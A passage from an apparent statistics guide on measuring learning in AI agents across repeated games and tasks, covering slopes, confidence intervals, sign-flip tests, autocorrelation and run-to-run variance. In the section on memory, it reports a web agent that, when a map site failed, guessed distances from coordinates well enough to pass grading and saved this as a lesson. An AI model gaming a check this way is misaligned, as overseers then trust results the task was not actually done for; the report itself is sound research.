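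Agarwal and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean to the median because the median ignores most of the data and therefore varies more. They raised one program's scores by a fixed percentage and checked how many runs it took to detect the change. With medians, it took 25 runs to detect a 25 percent improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10 percent improvement. Detection took fewer runs with the interquartile mean.

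These averages are steadier because they measure a typical game rather than total points. In the example with scores of 20 and 320, suppose the agent learns to get the large score in 20 percent of its games instead of 10. Its true mean rises from 50 to 80, but its true median and interquartile mean both stay at 20. Suppose instead that it learns to play safely and always scores 30. Its median then rises from 20 to 30, while its mean falls from 50 to 30. Median and mean learning curves can therefore move in opposite directions and both be correct, and whether the agent has improved depends on whether total points or a typical game matters more.

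Logarithms measure proportional change, so going from 100 to 200 points counts as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000. Experimenters take the logarithm of every score, calculate the mean and t interval, and convert the results back. The converted mean is the geometric mean, which for scores of 100 and 10,000 is 1,000, while the ordinary mean is 5,050. If the logarithms are roughly normal, the interval has the right coverage for the geometric mean, but it is of little use for estimating the ordinary mean. The method also fails if any score is zero, because zero has no logarithm. Adding 1 to every score avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the number added.

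Plotting ordinary means on a logarithmic axis changes how the curve looks, but the means remain just as sensitive to one huge score.

Researchers should choose an average before running the experiment. Someone who calculates the mean, median, interquartile mean and log mean, then reports whichever gives the steepest curve, has four chances to find an improvement that isn't real.

### NetHack: three games out of ten

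*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, October 2026) studied six models playing NetHack, a dungeon game in which many characters die early and a few score many times more. Each model had one run with 41 checkpoints, numbered 0 to 40. At each checkpoint, the agent played ten new games, reviewed them, and revised its notes and its own Python tools for the next ten.

At checkpoint 10, Claude Opus 5.5 had a mean score of 9,015 over ten games. Three of the games supplied 69 percent of the total, and the other seven averaged about 4,000. The model scored 25,822 in one game, and without it the mean would have been about 7,100. The split between the three best games and the rest implies a standard deviation of at least 8,100 points, almost as large as the mean. A t interval would therefore span at least 3,200 to 14,800, and it would be only a rough guide because the scores are so skewed.

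Between checkpoints 10 and 40, the means ranged from 3,518 to 16,689. If scores at the other checkpoints were similarly spread out, luck in individual games would typically give 31 such means a range of about 10,000 points even if the agent's skill stayed the same. Much of what looks like repeated learning and forgetting could therefore be luck, which is consistent with Singh and colleagues' description of this part of the curve as a variable plateau.

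Averaging over several checkpoints makes single games less important. The paper compares the first three checkpoints (30 games) with the last five (50 games):

| Model | Mean score, checkpoints 0–2 | Mean score, checkpoints 36–40 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,019 | 5,831 | +189% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 1,500 | about 1,900 | +27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 680 | about 800 | +18% |
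| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 700 | about 730 | +4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 570 | about 420 | −26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 210 | about 120 | −43% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gained about 3,800 points. If its late games had a standard deviation of about 8,000, the mean of 50 of them would have a standard error of about 1,100. The gain is more than three times that, so luck in individual games is unlikely to explain it. The other models changed by far fewer points, and how their changes compare depends on whether they are measured in points or proportionally. Claude Opus 5 gained 400 points and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 90, but Luna's change is proportionally larger.

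The median is a useful check because three huge scores out of ten can't raise it much. Singh and colleagues plot the median at each checkpoint but don't report its values. They describe Claude Opus 5.5's gain in the median as also persistent, so the improvement doesn't seem to come only from a few exceptional games.

The paper also fits the 41 checkpoint means with a curve that rises and then levels off. For Claude Opus 5.5, the curve rises by 68.95 points on a rescaled axis, or about 4,350 NetHack points, which is close to the simple difference between early and late means. The p-value for this rise is 8 × 10⁻⁷ if the scores vary as the fit assumes. None of the other five models had a significant rise.

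That tiny p-value accounts for the scatter of scores within one run but not for differences between runs, because each model had only one. Claude Opus 5.5 built its library of notes and tools at checkpoint 1 and mostly extended it afterwards. It also settled early on a strategy of digging down quickly if it found a digging tool and otherwise fighting monsters first to gain experience. In a second run, with different luck in the first ten games, it might have settled on a worse strategy and stayed with it. More checkpoints in the first run would make the p-value even smaller but wouldn't show how much results vary between runs.

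The comparison between models has the same weakness, and the conditions weren't quite equal. All six models played the same ten games at each checkpoint, so easier games are unlikely to have caused the rise. But at checkpoint 10, Claude Opus 5.5 was using a later version of the software around the game than the other five models. Its version had a guard against crashes, which activated in two of its ten games. Without those two games, its mean was still 7,806. The experiment is strong evidence that this run of Claude Opus 5.5 improved, but it can't show how much another run would improve or how often a run would fail to improve.

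## Fitting the line and putting an interval on its slope

With several runs, experimenters can measure how much the trend itself varies from run to run, which was not possible in the NetHack study. The slope of the fitted line is a convenient measure of the trend because it reduces the whole curve to one number, so one interval is enough.

### The slope and its standard error

Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. For games numbered 1 to T, whose middle is (T + 1)/2, that line has

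slope = sum of [(game number − middle) × score] / sum of (game number − middle)².

With ten games, the middle is 5.5 and the denominator is 82.5. The first of the five invented runs has scores of 42, 21, 47, 30, 64, 52, 49, 83, 71 and 35. The products are −4.5 × 42, −3.5 × 21 and so on up to 4.5 × 35, and they add up to 256. Dividing by 82.5 gives a slope of 3.1 points per game. The slope is positive even though the last score is lower than the first, because the scores in between tended to rise.

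Games near the ends of the sequence affect the slope most. Adding ten points to the tenth game's score raises the slope by 0.55, while adding them to the sixth raises it by only 0.06.

If the games are independent and equally noisy, the slope of the averaged curve has

standard error = σ / √(R × T(T² − 1)/12),

where σ is the per-game standard deviation and R is the number of runs. The last part, T(T² − 1)/12, is a shortcut for the denominator of the slope, the sum of the squared distances from the middle. It grows quickly with T because a longer sequence has more games and also spreads them further apart. For unevenly spaced checkpoints the shortcut fails, and the sum has to come from the actual positions.

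In the invented experiment, the standard error of the slope is 20/√(5 × 82.5), or 0.98 points per game. The fitted rise is nine times the slope, so its standard error is 8.9 points. If no learning occurs, 95 percent of fitted rises fall between about −17 and 17 points, and about one fitted line in four rises or falls by more than 10 points.

Short sequences give very imprecise slopes. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* describes rats that practise balancing on a rotating rod for three days, and warns that one slip can change a rat's slope dramatically. If each game's score has a standard deviation of 20 points, the slope of a three-game run has a standard deviation of 14 points per game, compared with 2.2 for a ten-game run.

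The formula also assumes that every run has the same true slope, but a wrong lesson in the notes can hold back a whole run. If the true slopes differ between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points per game, the standard error in the example rises from 0.98 to √(2²/5 + 0.98²), or 1.33. We don't know this variation in advance, so we have to compute the interval from the runs.

### A slope for each run

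The safest method has two steps: fit a line to each run separately, then treat the slopes as the data. Vossoughi, Ayatollahi and colleagues (2012), in *On summary measure analysis of linear trend repeated measures data*, trace the idea to John Wishart, who used it in 1938 to study how fast bacon pigs grow. For the five invented runs, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Slopes: the five fitted lines have slopes of 3.1, −0.6, 2.4, 0.2 and 1.9 points per game.
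2. Mean: the average slope is 1.4, which is a fitted rise of 12.6 points over the nine steps from first to last game.
3. Standard error: the slopes have a standard deviation of 1.55, and 1.55/√5 = 0.69.
4. Interval: with 4 degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.78, so the interval runs from −0.5 to 3.3 points per game. As a fitted rise, that is −5 to 30 points.

The interval includes zero, as it should for an agent that learns nothing. With 1.96 in place of 2.78, it would run from 0.04 to 2.8, and the experimenters would report a significant improvement.

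Each run supplies one slope, however many games it has. The spread of the slopes already includes both the luck within games and any lasting differences between runs, so the method stays valid when the games within a run depend on one another. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) reports simulations of a similar analysis, with one mean difference per subject instead of a slope. The t test's false-positive rate stayed at 5 percent regardless of the number of subjects.

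Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, used the two-step method on people who worked on up to 75 visual puzzles in random order. They fitted a line to each person's results and ran a t test on the 218 slopes. People started their answers sooner as the session went on, but their difficulty score rose by 0.005 per puzzle, or about 0.4 over the full set. The score runs from 1 for a puzzle solved at the first attempt to 4 for one never solved, so the rise means they did worse. With 218 slopes, even this small trend was about four standard errors from zero.

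Studies of language-model agents have far fewer slopes. Li and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of the slopes from three runs, which is enough to calculate the interval. These are three of their results for PrimordialSoup, the game about reaction recipes:

| Agent | Mean slope ± standard deviation | 95 percent t interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.4 ± 1.1 | 7.5 to 13.2 |
| Kimi K3, writing lessons after each game | 9.7 ± 5.7 | −4.6 to 23.9 |
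| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.8 ± 10.9 | −21 to 33 |

The first two agents have almost the same average slope, but only the first has clearly improved. Three runs of the second agent are compatible with a decline.

### Why the averaged curve looks more certain than it is

Most published lines are fitted to the averaged curve, and this gives exactly the same slope as the two-step method. The slope is a weighted sum of scores, and the weights depend only on the game number, so it makes no difference whether the averaging comes before or after the fitting. *The Design of Observational Longitudinal Studies* (2022) proves this for any group of subjects measured at the same times. Li and colleagues calculate their slopes from averaged curves and confirm that averaging the slopes of single runs reproduces them, apart from rounding. (The two answers can differ if some runs stop early.)

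The standard errors differ. A regression on the averaged points estimates its standard error from the scatter of those points around the line. It doesn't use the individual runs, so the standard error doesn't account for differences between their slopes.

As an extreme example, suppose five runs follow perfectly straight lines with slopes of 6, 5, 3, −3 and −4. Their average is a straight line with a slope of 1.4, so the averaged points have no scatter and the regression returns a standard error of zero. But two of the five runs got steadily worse, and the two-step interval is −4.3 to 7.1.

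A regression on all fifty single games has a similar weakness unless it allows each run its own slope. When the runs do share one true slope, as in the invented experiment, the regression gives an interval about a quarter shorter on average than the two-step method. However, five runs are hardly enough to test whether they share a slope.

The same problem affects R², the share of the variation in the plotted points that the line accounts for. In the example of the five straight runs, R² is 1, though the data don't show whether the average slope is positive. R² measures how closely the averages follow a line, not whether five new runs would produce a similar line.

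Even without differences between runs, R² can be high by chance when there are few points. If the agent learns nothing, 5 percent of ten-game curves have an R² above 0.40, and 5 percent of five-game curves have one above 0.77. Averaging over more runs doesn't change these figures, because it shrinks the chance trend and the scatter around it in the same proportion.

### The sign-flip test

With so few slopes, a check that doesn't rely on the normal distribution is useful. The sign-flip test measures how often randomly flipping the signs of the slopes would produce an average at least as far from zero as the observed one.

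If the agent learns nothing and its games are interchangeable, any sequence of ten scores is as likely as the same scores in reverse order. Reversing the order changes the sign of the slope but not its size. So each run's slope is equally likely to be positive or negative, even when the scores are heavily skewed.

The five observed slopes have sizes of 3.1, 0.6, 2.4, 0.2 and 1.9 and add up to 7.0. Five signs can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways. Three of the combinations give a sum of at least 7.0:

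- All five slopes positive: 8.2.
- Only the 0.2 negative: 7.8.
- Only the 0.6 negative, as observed: 7.0.

Their mirror images give sums of −7.0 or lower, so 6 of the 32 sums are at least this extreme, and the p-value is 0.19. The t test on the same slopes gives 0.11, and neither p-value is close to significance.

The main limitation is the small number of combinations. With five runs, the most extreme result is that all five slopes have the same sign, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625. Even an agent that improved enormously in every run would miss the usual threshold of 0.05. The smallest possible p-value is 0.25 with three runs and 0.031 with six. A one-sided test for improvement can reach 0.031 with five runs, but experimenters must choose it before they see the data.

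Researchers in other fields run into the same limit. *EEG Evidence Reveals Zolpidem-Related Alterations and Prognostic Value in Disorders of Consciousness* compares brain recordings before and after a drug in subgroups with only 16 possible sign patterns. The smallest possible p-value was 0.059, so no effect could have been significant.

Comparing two separate groups, such as four runs with memory and four without, requires shuffling the group labels instead of the signs. *LigHTS*, a laboratory study of hydrogels, notes that two groups of four have 70 possible arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.029. Correcting for two or more comparisons can raise this above 0.05, so the study reports confidence intervals for such pairs.

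The sign-flip test can also provide an interval. The experimenters subtract a candidate value from every slope, repeat the test and keep the candidate if the test doesn't reject it. The differences all have the same sign only when the candidate lies outside the range of the observed slopes, so with five runs that range, −0.6 to 3.1, is a 93.75 percent confidence interval. No finite interval from this test reaches 95 percent. The range is close to the t interval of −0.5 to 3.3.

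*On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives step-by-step instructions for the test and the interval in economic data, and describes the method as suitable for as few as five groups of observations. *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025) gives the main condition, which is that changing the signs of the separate groups' estimates must leave their distribution at least approximately the same. For an interval, this means that run slopes must scatter symmetrically around the true average. They may not do so if most runs show no learning and a few show a lot.

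The flips must apply to whole runs. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* criticises a sign-flip test on results from overlapping parts of one dataset, because the test wrongly treats those results as independent and gives too many false positives. Flipping the signs of game-to-game changes would be a similar mistake. Every score except the first and last is part of two changes, so a lucky game between them produces a large rise followed by a large fall.

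### Learning gain

Learning gain is the average of the last few games minus the average of the first few. Li and colleagues use three games at each end of a ten-game sequence and two at each end of a five-game sequence. Finding the interval again takes two steps, computing the gain for each run and then a t interval over the gains.

With k games at each end, the standard error of the learning gain is σ × √(2/(kR)), which is 20 × √(2/15), or 7.3 points, in the invented experiment. The first three games are centred on game 2 and the last three on game 9, seven games apart. If scores change steadily, the gain divided by seven therefore estimates the slope, with a standard error of 1.04 points per game. That is only about 6 percent larger than the least-squares slope's standard error of 0.98, even though the gain leaves out the four games in the middle.

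Using only the first and last games is much worse, with a standard error of 1.41. *Linear mixed model vs two-stage methods* (2022) likewise notes that, for kidney patients, a slope calculated from the first and last measurements generally varies more because it discards the measurements in between. Splitting the ten games into two halves gives a standard error of 1.13. Three games at each end is the best choice for ten games, provided the experimenters fix that number in advance.

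Learning gain is often the better number to report because it is in points, and readers can understand it without knowing what a regression is. Slope also depends on the length of the sequence. A fitted rise of 20 points is 5 points per game over five games but only 2.2 over ten. Li and colleagues average slopes over games of both lengths, so the same rise counts for more than twice as much in a short sequence. Claude Opus 5.5 improved more than Gemini 3.5 Flash by learning gain (23.0 points against 19.8) but slightly less by slope (5.2 against 5.4). Both differences are within the noise between runs.

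### The Theil–Sen slope and rank tests

A single extreme score near the end of a run can dominate the least-squares slope. The Theil–Sen slope limits this effect because it is the median of the slopes between every pair of games in the run, which for ten games means 45 slopes.

In the first invented run, the Theil–Sen slope is 3.6, close to the least-squares slope of 3.1. If the game had no upper limit and the last score were 335 instead of 35, the least-squares slope would jump to 19.5, but the Theil–Sen slope would rise only to 7.1. With ten games, the Theil–Sen slope can withstand two wild scores because they affect only 17 of the 45 pairs, too few to control the median. For normally distributed scores, it is nearly as precise as least squares.

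Like the median in the previous section, the Theil–Sen slope describes typical games and can miss the ones that matter. If an agent that scores either 20 or 320, as in the earlier example, scores 320 in three of ten games, most pairs of scores are ties, so the slope is exactly zero even if all three large scores come at the end. The method suits games with occasional freak results, but not games where the agent is learning to produce such results more often.

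Rank tests use the order of the scores and ignore the size of the differences. Kendall's tau is the fraction of pairs of games in which the later score is higher, minus the fraction in which it is lower. In the first invented run, the later score is higher in 31 of the 45 pairs and lower in 14, so tau is 17/45, or 0.38. Ten scores in random order give a tau at least this far from zero about 16 percent of the time. Spearman's correlation works similarly, using the rank of each score.

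These tests detect any steady rise, whether straight or curved, and taking logarithms of the scores doesn't change the result. But they don't measure how many points the agent gained. They are worth using when only the direction of the trend matters, or when the scores are ordered categories, such as bronze, silver and gold.

A rank test on the averaged curve has the same fault as a regression on it. In the example with five perfectly straight runs, the average rises at every step, and the test gives a p-value below one in a million. The solution is again to calculate tau for each run and compare the five values with zero. Vossoughi and colleagues mention psychiatric studies that use tau this way, as a summary for each patient.

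*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) looks for a trend over 15 rounds of auctions by comparing the first and last five rounds, fitting a slope and running a Spearman test. None of the three methods detects one. Their agreement is reassuring, but the results aren't separate pieces of evidence because they all come from the same scores.

### Mixed-effects models

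A mixed-effects model fits all runs at once. It assumes an average line for the agent, gives each run its own deviation from that line, and adds noise for each game. Runs can differ from the average line in starting level only, or in slope as well. For complete runs of equal length, a model with varying slopes gives the same average slope as the two-step method.

A mixed-effects model helps most when runs are incomplete. If a run crashes after four games, its slope has a standard deviation of 8.9 points per game, compared with 2.2 for a full run. The simple two-step average gives both slopes the same weight, while a mixed-effects model gives the short run less. *Estimand framework development for eGFR slope estimation and comparative analyses* (2025), which compares methods for measuring the decline of kidney function, also describes the two-step method as simple but particularly sensitive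 to missing data.

With few runs, it is hard to estimate how much the slopes vary. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (Delphin, Soraruf and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people who repeatedly assembled and dismantled a piston with different amounts of on-screen help. The researchers tried to let the slopes vary between people, but the calculation failed, so their final model lets only the level vary. They treat their estimates of learning speed as descriptive, which is the right degree of caution because a model without varying slopes can make an average slope look too certain.

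Vossoughi and colleagues tested the effect of using a wrong model by simulating two groups of five subjects, with ten measurements per subject. The data had no true trend, but neighbouring measurements were correlated. A mixed-effects model that assumed independent errors gave a significant trend in 28 percent of the datasets, compared with 6 percent for the two-step method. With fifty subjects per group, the mixed-effects model's rate was still 26 percent.

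The two-step method is somewhat less sensitive than the correct mixed model. When the errors were independent, it detected a modest trend in 29 percent of datasets with five subjects per group, compared with 36 percent for the mixed model. The gap shrank as the number of subjects grew. The team recommends the two-step method as the first choice for small samples, and this advice fits learning curves with three to ten complete runs. A mixed-effects model becomes worthwhile with more runs, unequal run lengths or several conditions to compare.

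### What a straight line misses

Agents rarely improve by the same amount in every game. The next table shows the results of fitting the line and computing the learning gain on noise-free scores that rise by 20 points over ten games in different ways.

| True learning curve | Fitted rise | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise over all ten games | 20.0 | 15.6 |
| Steady rise up to game 4, then a plateau | 16.7 | 13.3 |
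| Single jump after game 1 | 9.8 | 6.7 |
| Single jump after game 5 | 27.3 | 20.0 |

The jump after the first game is realistic, since one game may be enough to learn what earns points. In *From Player to Master* (2026), language-model agents play games such as rock-paper-scissors repeatedly against the same opponent. The paper reports that agents with a trained memory system called MemoPilot improve sharply within the first few games. A fitted line spreads such a jump over the whole sequence and understates it by roughly half.

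When experimenters expect an early jump, they can compare the first game with the average of all later games. In the invented set-up, a 20-point jump after game one would put this difference 2.1 standard errors from zero, but the slope only 1.1. They need to choose the comparison before seeing the data, because some game in a flat curve will always look like a turning point.

A plateau makes the slope depend on when the experiment stops. Suppose an agent rises from 50 to 80 points over its first four games and stays there. The fitted slope is 8.0 points per game after five games, 2.8 after ten and 0.8 after twenty, although the agent has learned the same amount each time. If an agent improves and then forgets, the slope can be zero.

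Score ceilings make it harder to compare how fast agents learn. In PrimordialSoup, GPT-6 Astra reached the maximum score in all three of Li and colleagues' runs, on average in the third of five games, and couldn't improve after that. The best human player reached the maximum in the first game, so that player's scores had no room to rise. A flat line at the maximum score reflects skill the player already has, not slow learning.

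If the curve flattens, one option is to fit the score against the logarithm of the game number, so that going from game 1 to game 2 counts as much as going from game 5 to game 10. Delphin and colleagues found that such a curve described their data better than a straight line. The two-step method works the same way, with one logarithmic slope per run. Alternatively, a model with a separate average for every game can follow any shape, but as *Estimand framework development for eGFR slope estimation and comparative analyses* points out, it may be less able to detect a roughly linear trend.

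Five runs are seldom enough to show which shape of curve is right. A logarithmic curve and a straight line that both rise from 40 to 60 points over ten games are never more than about 5 points apart, but each average in the invented experiment has a standard error of 8.9. So experimenters have to choose the shape from what they know about the game, before they see the scores.

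## When games in a run depend on one another

The slope in the invented experiment has a standard error of 0.98 points per game only if the games within a run are independent. They usually aren't when the agent keeps notes, because a lesson it draws from one lucky or unlucky game can affect every later game in that run.

### Fifty games are not fifty data points

Treating fifty games from five runs as fifty independent results gives intervals that are too narrow. Statisticians call this error pseudoreplication. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues report in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (2020) that in some fields more than half of published experiments contain it.

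Suppose the agent picks up a good or bad habit at the start of each run and keeps it. These habits shift whole runs up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck in single games adds a standard deviation of 17.3. A single score then has a standard deviation of √(10² + 17.3²) = 20 points, so if we treat all fifty games as independent, their average has a standard error of 20/√50, or 2.8. But the games come from only five runs, so the average includes only five habits. Its true variance is 10²/5 + 17.3²/50 = 26, which makes the standard error 5.1. A "95 percent" interval that assumes independent games would contain the true average only about 72 percent of the time. Longer runs help little, since the standard error would still be 4.5 with a hundred games per run.

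*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* describes the same mistake with rats. Researchers test ten rats on three days each and compare two groups of five as if they had thirty rats. They report a t statistic of 2.1 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.045. Ten rats provide only 8 degrees of freedom, which raises the p-value for the same t statistic to 0.069. The paper also cites a calculation for two groups of ten measurements, with a correlation of 0.30 between any two measurements in the same group. A standard t test then finds a difference between identical groups 37 percent of the time. An experimenter who compares ten games from one run with memory against ten games from one run without it is making the same kind of comparison.

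Some AI papers guard against the error by stating what they count as one data point. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning can make language models misbehave, groups each test question with its paraphrases and all their answers, then computes its statistics across these groups. For one measurement, counting every row of data separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold. A learning-curve study would likewise describe its sample as five runs of ten games each rather than as fifty games.

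### Autocorrelation

A habit can last for a whole run, but more often an agent adds a lesson, uses it for a few games and then revises it. Scores close together in a run then resemble each other more than scores far apart. Autocorrelation measures this resemblance as the correlation between scores a fixed number of games apart in the same run, after subtracting any overall trend. Here, ρ (rho) is the correlation between neighbouring games. If ρ is 0.5, a game 10 points above average is followed, on average, by one 5 points above average.

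In the simplest model, the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further game: 0.5 for neighbours, 0.25 for games two apart, 0.125 for games three apart. In a long run, each game has neighbours on both sides, and the variance of the run's average grows by a factor of

1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

For ρ = 0.5 this is 1.5/0.5, or 3. Thirty games then measure the run's average only as precisely as ten independent games would.

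With ten games the rule is only approximate. The first and last games have neighbours on one side only, which lowers the factor for the average from 3 to 2.6. The factor for the slope is 1.9, because the slope compares early games with late ones and some of the shared error cancels. In the invented experiment, the standard error of the slope would rise from 0.98 to 1.36 points per game.

Experimenters also cannot measure ρ well enough to correct for it. When the true value is 0.5, estimates from ten games average less than 0.3 and vary by about 0.3 from run to run.

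Ignoring even this moderate autocorrelation produces many false trends. If the agent learns nothing and ρ is 0.5, a regression on all fifty single games gives a significant trend in about one experiment in six. A regression on the averaged curve does so in about one in five.

### Scores that wander

In the extreme case, the effects of lessons never fade. Each game changes the agent's notes for better or worse, the next game starts from the changed notes, and the score has no tendency to return to its old level. The scores then form a random walk, in which each score is the previous one plus a random step.

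Random walks often look like trends. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated pairs of unrelated random walks of fifty values each and regressed one on the other. The slope was significant at the 5 percent level in about three-quarters of the trials. They estimated that a t statistic would have to exceed 11.2, instead of about 2, to keep false alarms at 5 percent. They also tried walks with independent noise added to every value, which resemble the scores of an agent whose skill wanders and whose individual games also depend on luck. The slope was still significant in 64 of 100 trials.

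Regressing scores on the game number raises much the same problem as regressing one random walk on another. Nelson and Kang (1983) report in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* that a straight line fitted to a trendless random walk has an R² of about 0.44, whatever the length of the series. With ten games, an R² above 0.40 is significant under a test that assumes the games are independent. If the scores actually follow a random walk, an ordinary regression will show a significant trend about half the time.

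Averaging several runs does not solve this. The average of five random walks is another random walk with smaller steps, so the false-alarm rate stays at about half. Phillips, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *HAR Testing for Spurious Regression in Trend*, show that the usual test's false-alarm rate approaches 100% as a random walk gets longer, even with a common correction for autocorrelation.

If scores follow a random walk, the agent may really have become better or worse during a run. But a rise in one run doesn't show that the agent tends to improve, because the next run is just as likely to decline. Scores limited to 0 to 100 can't drift indefinitely, so real agents' scores probably behave like something between independent games and a random walk.

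### Why the slopes of separate runs still work

Economists have only one history of each country, so they must correct for autocorrelation with formulas. Granger and Newbold recommend analysing changes from one period to the next instead of levels. Experimenters can do better by wiping the agent's notes and starting a new run.

The spread of the run slopes already includes the effect of lasting lessons, so an interval computed from them needs no estimate of ρ and no model of how lessons fade. It requires only that the runs be independent and their slopes roughly normal. The next table shows how often each method gives a statistically significant trend at the 5 percent level in five runs of ten games with no tendency to improve.

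| Scores within a run | Line fitted to the averaged curve | t interval over five run slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 5% |
| ρ = 0.5 | about 20% | 5% |
| Random walk | about 50% | 5% |

The price is a wider interval, which is appropriate because there is less information.

A single run, however long, can't supply such an interval, because one slope has no spread. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* uses simulated data to show why extra measurements of the same animals don't help. In its example, two rats come from a population with a mean of 50, and each is measured ten times. Treating the twenty measurements as independent gives an interval from 33 to 40, which misses the true mean. Using one average per rat gives −46 to 119, which is almost useless but accurately reflects how little information two rats provide. One rat would give no interval at all,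 and the NetHack study has the same problem because it has only one run per model.

### What memory does to the spread between runs

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, measured how much results differ when an agent with memory repeats the same sequence of tasks. Their agents did web-browsing tasks, such as finding a product in an online shop, rather than playing games. After each task, a language model wrote lessons into a memory for later tasks. Of the two memory systems tested, Agent Workflow Memory stores step-by-step procedures from successful attempts, and ReasoningBank stores more general lessons from successes and failures. They ran each setting three times with the small model GPT-5-mini and compared the results with three runs of the same agent without memory.

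The team found a lesson that spread this way. In some tasks the agent had to find a distance on a map website. When the site didn't load, the agent estimated the distance from coordinates with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe. The estimate was sometimes close enough to pass, so the agent stored the trick as a lesson. Chance affected how early the lesson entered the memory, and the earlier it did, the more often the agent used it afterwards. In the map tasks, ReasoningBank raised the standard deviation between runs from 1.3 to 3.9 percentage points.

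Across twelve groups of tasks and two memory systems, the spread between runs rose in 17 of 24 cases, and in 11 of those it rose by more than half. But a standard deviation from three runs is so imprecise that about 7 of the 24 cases would show an increase of more than half even if memory had no effect on the spread. With two other models, the spread rose with ReasoningBank in 12 of 24 cases, as many as expected by chance. Memory may well amplify the noise for GPT-5-mini, but the study doesn't establish that it does so in general.

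It does show that one run is not enough, with or without memory. On 180 programming-site tasks, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Bjarnason and colleagues similarly found that scores for coding agents without such a memory differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

The average benefit of memory was smaller than these gaps. On the 812 tasks of WebArena, which covers the most web domains of the study's main comparisons, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8 to 56.3 percent. Welch's t-test on three runs per group gave a p-value of 0.23. Adding three more runs per group left the gain almost unchanged, at 1.4 points, and lowered the p-value to 0.07. The gain may be real, but six runs per group aren't enough to establish it.

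The mechanism should also apply to games, because a game-playing agent writes notes after one attempt and reads them before the next. A lesson might have more influence in games, since the same situations come up in every game, whereas a trick for map tasks is irrelevant to shopping tasks. But repetition also gives the agent more chances to notice that a lesson is wrong. The size of the effects on web tasks therefore doesn't predict their size in any particular game.

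### Trends that come from the games

The interval over run slopes accounts only for what differs between runs, and runs often share the same sequence of games. If the games in that sequence get easier, every run improves, and the interval shows a rise that has nothing to do with learning.

The web tasks had the opposite problem. Their default order tended to go from easy to hard, perhaps because their writers had started with simple ones. In two of the three sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory passed about 75 percent of the early tasks and less than 40 percent of those after number 150. Its curve fell steeply even though it carried nothing from task to task and so could neither learn nor forget.

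One remedy is to shuffle the order of the games separately for each run. Differences in difficulty then become ordinary noise, which shows up in the spread of the slopes. Using a single shuffled order for all runs isn't enough, because it may happen to put the easy games last.

Shuffling can also change how much the agent learns. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the WebArena tasks, the success rate with ReasoningBank fell to 49.8 percent in one order and 50.7 in another, about 4.5 points below the agent without memory. Misleading lessons seem to explain part of the loss, because the lower rate rose from 49.8 to 52.7 percent when the model that wrote the lessons was given the scoring criteria, error messages and clearer instructions. The study tested only two shuffled orders, each shared by three runs, and on a second set of tasks ReasoningBank did slightly better than no memory in both orders.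 Still, a gain measured in one order may not appear in another. The shuffled result is the relevant one if users will bring tasks in no particular order.

Some games have a fixed order, such as levels that get harder. The remedy is a no-memory control, in which the same agent plays the same games with nothing carried over between them. Subtracting the control's average slope from the memory agent's average slope removes the trend caused by the games, provided harder games lower both agents' scores by about the same number of points.

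Using the same random seeds in every run makes the estimated slope less precise, even when difficulty doesn't change systematically. Suppose again that the deal of the cards contributes a standard deviation of 16 points and the model's sampling contributes 12. With separate deals for every run, the standard error of the slope is 0.98. If all five runs get the same sequence of deals, it rises to 1.86. For an agent that learns nothing, the fitted rise then has a standard deviation of 17 points instead of 9. The t interval doesn't account for this shared error, so it excludes zero in about 43 percent of experiments with such an agent.

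These figures are plausible. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, two AI agents each made three independent attempts at each of 80 problems. Later attempts succeeded 70 percent of the time when the first had succeeded and 6 percent of the time when it had failed. Differences between problems accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in outcomes (intraclass correlations of 0.66 and 0.69), similar to the 64 percent of variance that the deal accounts for in the card example.

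Experimenters can give each run its own seeds, or keep the shared seeds and add a control that plays the same deals. With five control runs, subtracting the control's average slope cancels the effect of the deals, and the difference has a standard error of 0.84.

### Runs that stop early

An averaged curve can also rise because the weaker runs stop early. Suppose five runs never improve and have lasting levels of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 points. If the two weakest stop after game five, the average jumps from 50 to 60, and a line fitted to the averaged curve rises by 13.6 points. Keeping only complete runs gives a flat line at 60.

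Goldstein, Suri and colleagues (2017) faced this question with human players in *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem*. In their online game, people opened boxes one at a time and won if they stopped at the one with the most money. The 6,537 players could quit whenever they liked, and only about half played five games or more. The share of games won rose quickly over the first few games, but perhaps only because better players stayed longer. So the team redrew the curve using only people who played at least seven games. It looked very similar, so the rise is unlikely to be explained by weaker players leaving.

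Keeping only complete runs does not help when runs stop for reasons related to learning. If agents with harmful notes tend to crash, the runs that finish will mostly be those that improved. Likewise, people who improve may be the ones who keep playing. Experimenters should report how many runs they started and why any stopped early. A crash caused by the agent's own moves should count as a low score instead of a missing game.

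## How a flat curve comes to look like improvement or decline

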